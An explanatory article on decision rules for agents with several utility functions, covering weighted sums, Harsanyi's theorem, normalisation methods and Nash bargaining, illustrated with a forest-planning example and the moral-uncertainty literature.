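# Agents that combine several utility functions by bargaining or voting

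## What must an agent with several goals decide?

In decision theory, the standard agent has one utility function, a scale that gives higher numbers to better outcomes, and it takes the option with the highest number. Many agents have several utility functions. A person may be unsure which moral theory is right, and an organisation or a computer program may contain parts that favour different outcomes. Such an agent can still perform only one action, so it needs a rule for making a single choice from all of its functions. Philosophers and economists have proposed many such rules, and computer scientists have begun to adopt them. Some rules add utilities together, some treat the functions as parties to a bargain, and others hold an imaginary vote among them.

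A component is a goal, moral theory or subagent whose utility function the agent combines with others. Its weight is the share of influence it starts with. The option set contains the alternatives the agent can choose between in a given decision.

A small invented case will serve throughout. A planner must decide what to do with a forest and has a timber goal, with weight 0.6, and a wildlife goal, with weight 0.4. The option set has three members:

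| Option | Timber utility | Wildlife utility |
|---|---|---|
| Log everything | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed use | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Full reserve | 0 | 1 |

Mixed use is a compromise option that scores fairly well on both components but highest on neither. The weights can be read in two ways. The planner may be one person who is 60% confident that timber is what matters, or an agency with a timber bureau and a wildlife bureau, whose charter gives the timber bureau 60% of the influence.

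### Unsure agents and divided agents

The literature on moral uncertainty deals with people who are unsure which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she has some credence (degree of belief) in several moral theories that rank her options differently.

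*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models a neural network as an agent made up of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The model takes a weighted sum of these utilities, a method from welfare economics, and converts it back into a distribution for the whole network.

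Deciding under moral uncertainty is formally nearly the same problem as making a group decision. MacAskill and colleagues map it onto social choice theory, the study of how to merge many people's preferences into one collective ranking, by treating each moral theory as a person and its ranking of the options as that person's preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, likewise picture a conflict between internal parts of an agent when only the whole agent can act. Results about elections and negotiations can therefore apply to moral uncertainty, with some adjustment. Theories don't count equally, as citizens usually do, so the right comparison is with weighted voting, where each theory's weight is the agent's credence in it. Theories also differ in how much information they supply, since some measure how much better one option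 is than another and others only rank the options.

The analogy is weakest for strategic behaviour. A wildlife bureau can exaggerate its losses or threaten to hold up permits, but a moral theory can do neither, and the person who has credence in it already knows how it rates each option. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give a voting rule no credit for being hard to manipulate, though this would count heavily in its favour in a real election. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about bargaining, which is only a metaphor when the parties are theories. A failed negotiation between two bureaus has an actual outcome, but there is no obvious fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree.

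If the components are real subagents, many rules for combining their goals give them a reason to lie. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on merging utility functions, any rule that rescales and adds the components' utility functions will sometimes reward a component for submitting a false one, unless the rule is wasteful or simply obeys one component. This does not settle whether capable subagents would exploit the rule, or accept it at all.

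Even honest parts with identical goals can fail to behave like one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes two agents that share a utility function, each choose 0 or 1, and each respond as well as possible to the other. Both choosing 1 is stable, but so is both choosing 0, because neither agent gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. So the arithmetic of combining utilities works for either kind of agent, but using it to predict what a group of real parts will do requires extra assumptions about honesty and coordination.

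### What a utility number means

The 0.45 in the forest table comes from comparing mixed use with a lottery, which is an option that selects among other options with fixed probabilities. Suppose that, for timber alone, mixed use is exactly as good as a lottery with a 45% chance of logging everything and a 55% chance of the full reserve. Then mixed use is 45% of the way up the timber scale.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this method works for any ranking of lotteries that is orderly enough. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the conditions in plain words:

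- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: a lottery that matches or beats another also matches or beats whatever that other one matches or beats.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third lottery into two others does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst beats the middle one, and some other mixture of them loses to it.

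Given these axioms, there are utility numbers such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The proof mostly works by substitution. For example, in a lottery with an even chance of mixed use or logging everything, we can replace mixed use with its equivalent gamble. The overall chance of logging everything is then 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.725, with the full reserve otherwise. So the lottery has a timber utility of 0.725, which is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, 0.45 and 1.

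The procedure doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit. The planner put the best timber outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, but 200 and 50 would have worked equally well. If a function u represents a ranking, so does ku + c for any positive number k and any number c, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

This matters as soon as anyone tries to add. The most discussed rule for combining components is the weighted sum, which multiplies each component's utility by its weight, adds the results and takes the option with the highest total:

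V(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

Here a is an option, and each w is the weight of the component with utility function u. When the weights are credences, philosophers call the rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. The rule treats doubt about morality as expected utility theory treats doubt about the weather. In the forest example, logging everything scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, mixed use scores 0.45 and the full reserve scores 0.4, so the planner logs everything.

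Doubling all the wildlife utilities changes the totals to 0.6, 0.63 and 0.8, so the planner now declares a full reserve, although neither component ranks any option or lottery differently from before. (Adding a constant doesn't change the choice, because it raises every option's total equally.) Adding up the utilities therefore has no definite meaning until someone has chosen how large a unit on one scale is compared with a unit on another.

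It is easy to make that choice without noticing. In *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on giving machines moral guidance, a robot chooses between two rooms. The left room gets 1 from a utilitarian evaluation and 0 from a rule-based one, while the right room gets 0 and 3. After weighting by credences that the paper adjusts to the context, the right room totals 1.2 and the left 0.2, so the robot goes right. But the paper stipulates the 3. Replacing it with 0.4 would keep the rule-based ranking the same but lower the right room's total to 0.16, and the robot would go left.

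Using each theory's own numbers unchanged does not help either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* imagines an agent in an empty universe who can create one person or a thousand people who are each less happy. Average utilitarianism ranks these options by average happiness and total utilitarianism by the sum. The total view's numbers are much larger, so it determines the choice even if the agent thinks it very unlikely to be true. This problem is called swamping, where a component with a small weight decides almost everything. The usual remedy is normalisation, which rescales the functions so that some measure of their spread is equal.

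### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities, despite the trouble with scale, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, connected a society's ranking of outcomes with the rankings of its members, who correspond here to the agent's components. Greaves states the result exactly in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Suppose that every component's ranking of lotteries and the overall ranking all satisfy the expected utility axioms. Suppose also that the overall ranking favours every Pareto improvement, a change that is better for at least one component and worse for none, and that it treats two lotteries as equal when every component does. This second assumption is called ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how a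 lottery will turn out. Under these assumptions, the overall ranking must be a weighted sum of the components' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a simple proof that applies to the forest example. Suppose a fire would leave neither timber nor wildlife, with utilities (0, 0) and an overall value of zero. Let w be the overall value of (1, 0), a complete timber success without wildlife, and let v be the overall value of (0, 1). One coin toss yields either mixed use, (0.45, 0.45), or the fire. Another yields either (0.45, 0) or (0, 0.45). Both tosses give each component an even chance of 0.45 or 0, so by the Pareto premise they are equally good overall.

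The outcome (0.45, 0) is as good for both components as a 45% chance of (1, 0) and the fire otherwise, so its overall value is 0.45w. By the same reasoning, (0, 0.45) is worth 0.45v. Half the value of mixed use must then equal half of 0.45w + 0.45v, so mixed use is worth 0.45w + 0.45v. This version of the proof assumes that outcomes can be recombined freely, so that a forest worth (0.45, 0) is at least logically possible.

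The argument does not determine the sizes of w and v, which express how much a complete success for timber counts against a complete success for wildlife, the question the planner started with. Since units are arbitrary, one can choose scales with the weights built in, and the sum then looks unweighted. Greaves holds that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because utilities built from entirely separate rankings have no common unit and their plain sum is undefined. For an unsure agent, the number that multiplies each utility function is a credence times a conversion factor between scales, and the theorem supplies neither.

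*Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that, when lotteries are available and ties are set aside, any result that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement maximises some weighted sum of the utility functions. Any single choice made by a bargaining rule can therefore be described as maximising a weighted sum, with weights chosen to fit that decision. But an agent that satisfies Harsanyi's premises over one fixed ranking of lotteries must use the same weights in every decision.

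Breaking the premises can leave everyone worse off. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about an AI that would have to merge everyone's preferences, warns that this can happen under any rule other than a weighted sum. In the forest example, a planner who settles on mixed use out of fairness gets 0.45 for each goal. A coin toss between logging everything and the full reserve gives each goal an expected 0.5, so it is a Pareto improvement before the coin lands.

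Still, some people would choose mixed use, and they have reasons to. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for lotteries, and that others reject Independence. Someone who values giving each goal a fair chance may rank a coin toss above both of its prizes even when the prizes are equally good, which Independence forbids. The theorem also does not apply to a component that lacks a utility function of the required kind, and some moral theories may lack one. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that Kant's ethics gives any meaning to how much worse murder is than lying, beyond the claim that it is worse.

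### Following the largest component

An agent could avoid scales by following the component with the largest weight and ignoring the rest. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. Edward Gracely defended a version in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended another in 2014. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, grant that it is easy to apply and needs no comparison between theories. Under this rule the forest planner logs everything, because the component that favours logging has a weight of 0.6 and the other has 0.4.

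Following the favourite goal can give different results depending on how the goals are divided. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own interest. If this person divides the 90% evenly among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite. The rule can then require an act that the person is 90% sure is wrong. The same problem arises if the forest planner splits the timber goal into a hardwood goal and a softwood goal, each with weight 0.3 and the old timber utilities. Wildlife now has the largest weight, 0.4, and the forest becomes a reserve. The weighted sum doesn't change, because the two timber goals still have a combined weight of 0.6.

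Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as versions of one theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice in which they prescribe different actions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this makes almost every variant a separate theory. In their example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give to benefits for the worse off. My Favourite Theory still selects an unequal distribution that is right according to utilitarianism but wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

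A related rule, My Favourite Option, picks the option most likely to be permissible. This fixes the counting problem in Tracy's case, since the 98 small credences all support the same act. But like the original rule, it ignores how wrong an act might be. If an agent has 51% credence that an act is permissible and its alternative slightly wrong, and 49% credence that the act is gravely wrong and the alternative permissible, both rules choose the act. Neither rule will pick an option that is slightly wrong on every theory to avoid one that might be terribly wrong, though MacAskill and colleagues consider that the sensible hedge.

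Gustafsson himself gave up My Favourite Theory in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, he did so because the rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some available alternative under every theory in which the agent has any credence.

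## How can utilities from different goals be put on one scale?

The weighted sum needs an exchange rate between the components' units, and normalisation methods derive one from the utility functions. Each method divides every function by a chosen measure of its spread, so that all the functions have a spread of 1. Suppose the forest planner has four options, and birds nest only in the northern half of the forest. The timber utility is the number of units of timber. The wildlife utility is 1 if the northern half survives and 0 if it does not.

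| Option | Timber utility | Wildlife utility |
|---|---|---|
| Log everything | 10 | 0 |
| Log the north | 5 | 0 |
| Log the south | 5 | 1 |
| Full reserve | 0 | 1 |

Range normalisation divides timber by 10 and leaves wildlife unchanged. With weights of 0.6 for timber and 0.4 for wildlife, logging everything scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and logging the south scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The other two options score less, so the planner logs the south.

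Variance normalisation divides each utility function by its standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Timber has a mean of 5 and a variance of (25 + 0 + 0 + 25)/4 = 12.5, so its standard deviation is about 3.54. Wildlife's standard deviation is 0.5. Logging everything now scores 0.6 × 10/3.54 ≈ 1.70 and logging the south scores 0.6 × 5/3.54 + 0.4 × 1/0.5 ≈ 1.65, so the planner logs everything.

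The methods disagree about how much timber a unit of wildlife is worth. Logging the south instead of everything costs 5 units of timber and gains 1 of wildlife, which is worthwhile, given the weights, if a wildlife unit is worth more than 7.5 timber units. Six methods appear in the literature, and they set the rate as follows:

| Method | Spread that becomes 1 | Timber units per wildlife unit |
|---|---|---|
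| Range | max u − min u | 10 |
| Max-mean | max u − mean u | 10 |
| Mean-min | mean u − min u | 10 |
| Variance | √(average of (u(a) − mean u)²) | 7.07 |
| Mean absolute difference | average of \|u(a) − u(b)\| over all pairs of options | 7.5 |
| Median deviation | average of \|u(a) − median u\| | 5 |

Mean absolute difference happens to produce an exact tie here. If a component rates every option the same, its spread is zero and we can't divide by it, but that component doesn't affect the choice anyway.

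### The case for range

Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral uncertainty in 2000, under the name Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each decision, each theory's best available option counts as equally right, and each theory's worst as equally wrong. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely theories. One gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 90 and 100. Without rescaling, C has a slightly higher expected value than B, 50 against 49.5. Dividing the second theory's values by ten gives 0, 9 and 10, and B then wins with an expected value of 9, against 5 for both A and C.

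Lockhart defended the principle by analogy with elections, which count every qualified voter's vote equally however strongly the voter feels. Max-mean and mean-min normalisation entered the literature as objections to using the range. Andrew Sepielli replied to Lockhart in 2013 that this defence does not single out the range, since one could equally equalise the gap between the mean and the maximum. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint in 1970 about comparing people's utilities. One could set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1, which amounts to mean-min normalisation if everyone has the same number of options.

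Economists have since found better arguments for it. They call the sum of range-normalised utilities relative utilitarianism, and Dhillon and Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a simpler derivation that starts from Harsanyi's theorem. To the expected utility axioms and the Pareto principle they add anonymity, which says that swapping two people's preferences changes nothing. They then consider two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice:

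- The ranking of the available options must not depend on how people rate unavailable ones.
- Removing an option must not change how the remaining ones rank.

No rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions at once, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one condition at a time. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person rates it as good as some lottery over that set. If the ranking must stay the same only when comparable options are removed, the only possible rule rescales each person's utilities to the same range within the option set, then adds them. If instead the planner may consider people's ratings of unavailable options, except comparable ones, the only possible rule equalises the ranges over all possible options before adding. Both theorems need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

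Anonymity gives every voter the same weight, but goals can still be weighted unequally by giving them different numbers of voters. For example, three identical timber voters and two identical wildlife voters reproduce the planner's weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The assumption about comparable options is more contentious. Under it, an option that falls between others on everyone's scale must not affect the ranking, so only the extremes set the scale. Variance normalisation violates this assumption because intermediate options change the variance. Someone who thinks the scale should reflect how options cluster has little reason to accept it.

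*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends the approach to people who also disagree about probabilities. The ordinary Pareto principle is too strong in that case, because people can agree on an act for incompatible reasons. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) measures each person's utility range only over the Pareto frontier, the options where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Otherwise, an option that is worse for everyone can stretch one person's scale and change how the other options rank.

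### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, assess all six methods by a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They want the procedure to be neutral about which theory is true, and they point out that a natural-looking exchange rate can easily favour one theory. If the agent scales average and total utilitarianism to assign the same values to worlds with one inhabitant, the total view far outweighs the average view in a world of billions. If it scales them to match in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants instead, the average view determines nearly every decision.

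Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first test the methods on four kinds of theory, including top-heavy theories, which rate most options close to the maximum and a few as terrible, and bottom-heavy theories, which rate most options close to the minimum and a few as excellent. Suppose a top-heavy theory rates nine options at 1 and one at 0, and a bottom-heavy theory rates nine at 0 and one at 1. The gap between maximum and mean is 0.1 for the top-heavy theory and 0.9 for the bottom-heavy one. Max-mean makes these gaps equal, so it stretches the top-heavy theory nine times as much. Mean-min has the opposite bias. The two theories contain the same differences with the signs reversed, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no justification for treating them unequally and reject both methods.

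Bipolar and outlier theories provide a test of range normalisation. A bipolar theory sorts options into two clusters, such as permissible acts and violations of rights, with little variation inside each. An outlier theory rates most options about the same but a few as extremely good or extremely bad. Range normalisation depends only on each theory's extremes, so it gives the bipolar theory much more influence than the outlier theory in ordinary decisions.

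In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On the absolutist theory, the difference between lying and telling the truth spans the whole range, so it counts for 0.01 after weighting by her credence. On the utilitarian theory, if agony is as bad as happiness is good, saving a family of four is worth 4 lives out of a range of 20 billion, which counts for about 0.0000000002. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and the absolutist theory also prevails in almost every other decision that involves lying. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

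Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist theory's advantage, since a two-cluster theory has a large standard deviation for its range. Whether the reduction is enough for Sophie depends on numbers the example doesn't give. If half of all options are wrong under the absolutist theory, lying scores two standard deviations lower than not lying, or 0.02 lower after weighting. Saving four people outweighs this only if the utilitarian standard deviation is below about 200 lives.

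The example also counts only against equalising ranges over all possible options, whereas Lockhart equalised them within each decision. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, both theories have their full range at stake, and the theory with 99% credence wins.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they cannot use such cases to choose between variance, mean absolute difference and median deviation, because nobody has clear intuitions about the small differences between these measures. They therefore offer two formal definitions of equal say.

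### Equal distance from indifference

A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on a decision, which suggests measuring a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from uniform. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to giving each theory the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

The distance between two utility functions is defined by treating each as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. With two options, A and B, a theory that gives them utilities of −4 and 1 is the point (−4, 1). The uniform functions, which give every option the same utility, form a diagonal line through points such as (0, 0) and (17, 17). The closest uniform function to any point gives every option that point's mean utility, so the closest to (−4, 1) is (−1.5, −1.5). Each coordinate differs by 2.5, so the straight-line distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²)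 ≈ 3.54. A theory at (3, 4) is only about 0.71 from the line, so normalisation has to multiply its utilities by a factor five times as large to give the two theories equal influence.

The sum under the square root is the number of options times the variance, so for a fixed number of options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Equalising the distances therefore equalises the variances.

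This definition of equal say leads to equal variance if we use straight-line distance. If we instead add up the gaps along each coordinate, the nearest uniform function sits at the median, and equal distance means equal median deviation. If we count only the largest gap, the nearest uniform function is halfway between the best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range, so equal distance means equal range.

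Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice. It is the only distance in the family that treats all directions in the space alike, but it is hard to see why that should matter for moral influence, and they attribute their choice partly to mathematical taste. The argument does exclude max-mean and mean-min, which do not correspond to any distance in the family. It also assumes that there are finitely many options and that all count equally.

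### Equal voting power

The other definition comes from the study of elections, where a voter's power is the chance of casting the deciding vote when every combination of the other votes is equally likely. Theories have credences instead of single votes, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what happens if the agent gains a tiny amount p of credence in some theory, without knowing how the rest of its credence is distributed.

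The extra credence p in the new theory can reverse the ranking of options A and B only if the other theories together come close to a tie between them. If the new theory rates A higher than B by d, it can overcome a deficit of roughly p × d. For small p, the chance that the deficit is that small is proportional to d. Reversals that involve three or more options are much rarer and can be ignored. Averaged over all pairs of options, a theory's chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to the mean absolute difference between its ratings. If equal say means an equal chance of deciding the outcome, the theories should be scaled so that this mean is the same for each.

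A utilitarian cares less about winning a decision over a pinprick than one over a million lives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore consider a theory's expected gain, which is its chance of winning a decision multiplied by the value of winning. If a theory's utilities for options A and B differ by d, reversing the choice in its favour gains it d. The chance of doing so is proportional to d, so the expected gain is proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance of the theory's utilities. Theories therefore have equal expected gains under variance normalisation, which scales their utilities to the same variance.

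The calculation assumes that, before the extra credence arrives, the agent considers every option equally likely to be available, independently of the others. It also requires comparing gains across theories, which have no common unit to begin with. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues solve this by measuring each theory's gain in the same normalised units that the agent uses to decide. They prove that normalising by variance is the only method that is self-consistent in this sense. This result is weaker than showing that theories gain equally on some independent scale.

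They conclude that variance is the best of the statistical methods because it is the only one supported by both definitions and, in their view, by the more natural version of each. This is a reasonable case for variance if the goal is equal say. But range normalisation is also supported by a distance measure and by Peitler and Schlag's theorems, so the formal results leave the choice open to someone who starts from different premises.

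### One decision or all of them

Every method also needs a set of options over which to measure the spread. Narrow normalisation uses only the options in the current decision, and broad normalisation uses all the decisions the agent might face.

Narrow methods can produce cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories, R, S and T:

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
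|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method gives each theory the same gap between them, so the agent chooses the option favoured by theories with more combined credence. It chooses B over A, because R and T favour B and have a combined credence of 0.7. It also chooses C over B, with a credence of 0.7, and A over C, with 0.6, so its choices form a cycle. A broad scale avoids this cycle. If these three options were the only ones the agent could ever face, the theories would already have equal spreads, and A, B and C would score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in every decision.

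Narrow methods also don't account for the possibility that a decision matters more on one theory than on another. Peitler and Schlag cite an example by the economist David Pearce, in which four of five children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth would die. With only these two outcomes on the scale, narrow range normalisation gives every child an equal stake, so the option in which the fifth child dies wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy gets almost no weight.

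But a broad scale requires a view about which options the agent might face and how often. Even the number of options depends partly on how they are described. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. If the agent notices that one option can be carried out in two equivalent ways and counts it twice, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the exchange rate changes. They solve this by giving each option a share of the whole space of possibilities, so that dividing an option also divides its share and the variance stays the same. (Counting an option twice does not affect the range.) With suitable shares, even some theories with no best or worst option have a variance.

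Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the shares from the agent's fundamental prior, the credences it would have before any evidence about which decisions it will face. If they used its current credences, the scale would shift whenever the agent learned something, and the agent could choose one option knowing that it would afterwards wish it had chosen another. Almost nobody could state their fundamental prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this drawback because they are trying to say which choice is correct, and they leave how to find that choice in practice as a separate question.

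MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, published in the same year, which tentatively favours narrow normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a rule is of little use if nobody can apply it, and that people can at least survey the options in front of them. They are also less worried that a narrow scale misrepresents the stakes, because if two theories are truly incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a given decision. They accept that the verdicts of narrow normalisation may depend on which other options are available.

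### Best policy against random policy

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, came to a different view. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the options are whole policies, which specify what the agent would do in every situation. He finds max-mean the most appealing method because it compares the best policy with a random one, and an agent's job is to get from random results to the best ones. Range normalisation lets a goal's worst possible outcome affect its influence. The reason for this is less clear, and Armstrong suspects it invites extortion.

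Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets the methods as prices, paid in a component's own utility:

- The range is what a component would pay to take control of the decision from an enemy with exactly opposite goals.
- Max-mean is what it would pay to take control from a random process.
- Mean-min is what it would pay to replace the enemy with a random process.
- Mean absolute difference is what it would pay, on average, to get the better of two randomly drawn outcomes.

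Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities.

Armstrong's main objection to variance is that irrelevant information affects it. Suppose a goal cares about one choice, worth 0 or 1. There are two policies, and the standard deviation of the goal's utility over them is 0.5. If the agent will first see whether a document is in blue or black ink, with equal probability, there are four policies, because the agent can choose differently for each colour. Their expected utilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation drops to about 0.35, so normalisation scales up this goal's utilities by about 40% more, relative to goals whose choices don't come after seeing the ink. The range and the gap between maximum and mean do not change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' broad version seems to escape the objection, because it measures variance within each decision and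 then averages over decisions.

Range has the best formal properties in Armstrong's comparison. It also treats a goal and its exact opposite alike and is unaffected by duplicate options, while max-mean has neither property. A commenter on the essay pointed out that variance can be estimated from a random sample of policies, whereas range requires searching every policy for the best and worst, which is often infeasible.

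Armstrong later had doubts about the random policy behind max-mean. It is unclear what counts as random when one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, or when there are infinitely many options. A random policy also includes actions that no component would consider. Armstrong replaced the random policy with the random dictator, a lottery in which each component gets its favourite option with probability equal to its weight. This method divides each utility function by the gap between its maximum and its expected value under the lottery.

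This introduces a new problem, which Armstrong acknowledged. In the original forest example, with three options, the random dictator gives timber an expected utility of 0.6 and wildlife 0.4. The gaps to their maximum of 1 are 0.4 and 0.6, so the method scales up timber's utility more because timber has the larger weight. The sum then multiplies timber's utility by that weight again, which increases its advantage from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1.

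### Can an agent be unfair to a theory?

Sepielli also objected to the idea of fairness behind these methods, because a moral theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an accurate scale should reflect that, even if the theory then loses most of the time.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that normalisation can serve three purposes. The first is to describe how theories really compare. The objection has force here, and the three disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant. The second is to depart deliberately from the real comparison, so that improbable theories with huge stakes don't decide everything. The third is to supply a scale where no real comparison exists. In that case there are no true stakes to misrepresent, but the agent still has to choose an exchange rate, and equal influence is at least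 a principled way to choose one.

The reply works best for theories that are incomparable. An agent that knows how its theories compare but rescales them anyway ignores something it believes about the stakes, and it needs a further reason to do that. The objection hardly arises for a divided agent, because the timber and wildlife bureaus consist of people who can legitimately complain about their share of influence.

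Agents with different values could also negotiate without first agreeing on a common unit of utility. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues for this approach. Normalising utilities and adding them is one way to pick a point on the Pareto frontier, but a bargaining rule can pick one directly.

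## How does an agent choose by Nash bargaining?

*The Bargaining Problem* (John Nash, 1950) considers two people who could benefit from cooperating in more than one way and must agree on one. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and knows the other's preferences. Failing to cooperate has a utility of 0 for both, so each person's utility for an agreement is their gain from it. A lottery between two possible agreements also counts as a possible agreement. Nash's rule is to multiply the two people's gains and choose the agreement with the largest product.

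In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, each worth 2 to him, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife that are together worth 20 to him, so he gains 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him and gets things worth 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be 56.

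Jack gets the ball even though Bill's utility for it is 2 and Jack's is 1. These utilities are on separate scales, so Bill's higher number doesn't mean he wants the ball more. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would double the product for every bargain, so the same bargain would still have the highest product.

### Nash's conditions

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, count four:

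- Scale invariance: changing the units of someone's utility function does not change the agreement.
- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on the agreement.
- Symmetry: if the bargainers' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change the agreement. (This is a different condition from the Independence axiom for lotteries.)

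The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. For Bill and Jack, Bill's gains are divided by 12 and Jack's by 5. The two gains from any other agreement now add up to at most 2. If they added up to more than 2, the bargainers could mix a small chance of that agreement into the original one and get a product above 1, so the original agreement would not have had the largest product.

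The real agreements fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the bargainers must choose gains of 1 each from this set. Removing the added agreements does not change the choice, because the bargainers chose none of them. Scale invariance then lets us convert the result back to the original units.

Real negotiators might reach the same agreement without caring about these conditions. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite 1986 work by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in which the Nash solution is the limiting result of several models of step-by-step bargaining. This is a reason to expect two bureaus to reach the Nash solution. A person's moral theories do not make offers to each other, so the case for applying the rule to them depends on the conditions.

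### Unequal weights

The symmetry condition gives the bargainers equal influence, but the forest planner's goals have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. According to the economists Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a version with unequal weights in 1972. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral uncertainty, with the agent's credences as the weights. The agent chooses the option with the largest weighted Nash product:

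N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here each p is a component's weight, and each d is its utility at the disagreement point, the outcome if the components fail to agree. The agent can choose only options that give every component at least its disagreement utility.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order of the options:

log N(a) = p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + … + pₙ log(uₙ(a) − dₙ)

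So the rule maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is why scales don't matter. Multiplying a component's utilities by k adds p log k to every option's total, so the order of the options doesn't change. Adding a constant to its utilities has no effect, because the constant is also added to d and cancels. Doubling the wildlife utilities reversed the result of the plain weighted sum, but it makes no difference here.

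The rule still needs utility functions that measure how much better one option is than another, so it can't use a component that only ranks the options.

In the original forest example, logging everything has utilities of (1, 0) for timber and wildlife, mixed use has (0.45, 0.45), and the full reserve has (0, 1). Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0). Logging everything and the full reserve each leave one component with no gain, so their products are zero. Mixed use has a product of 0.45^0.6 × 0.45^0.4 = 0.45. If the planner can't use lotteries, it chooses mixed use.

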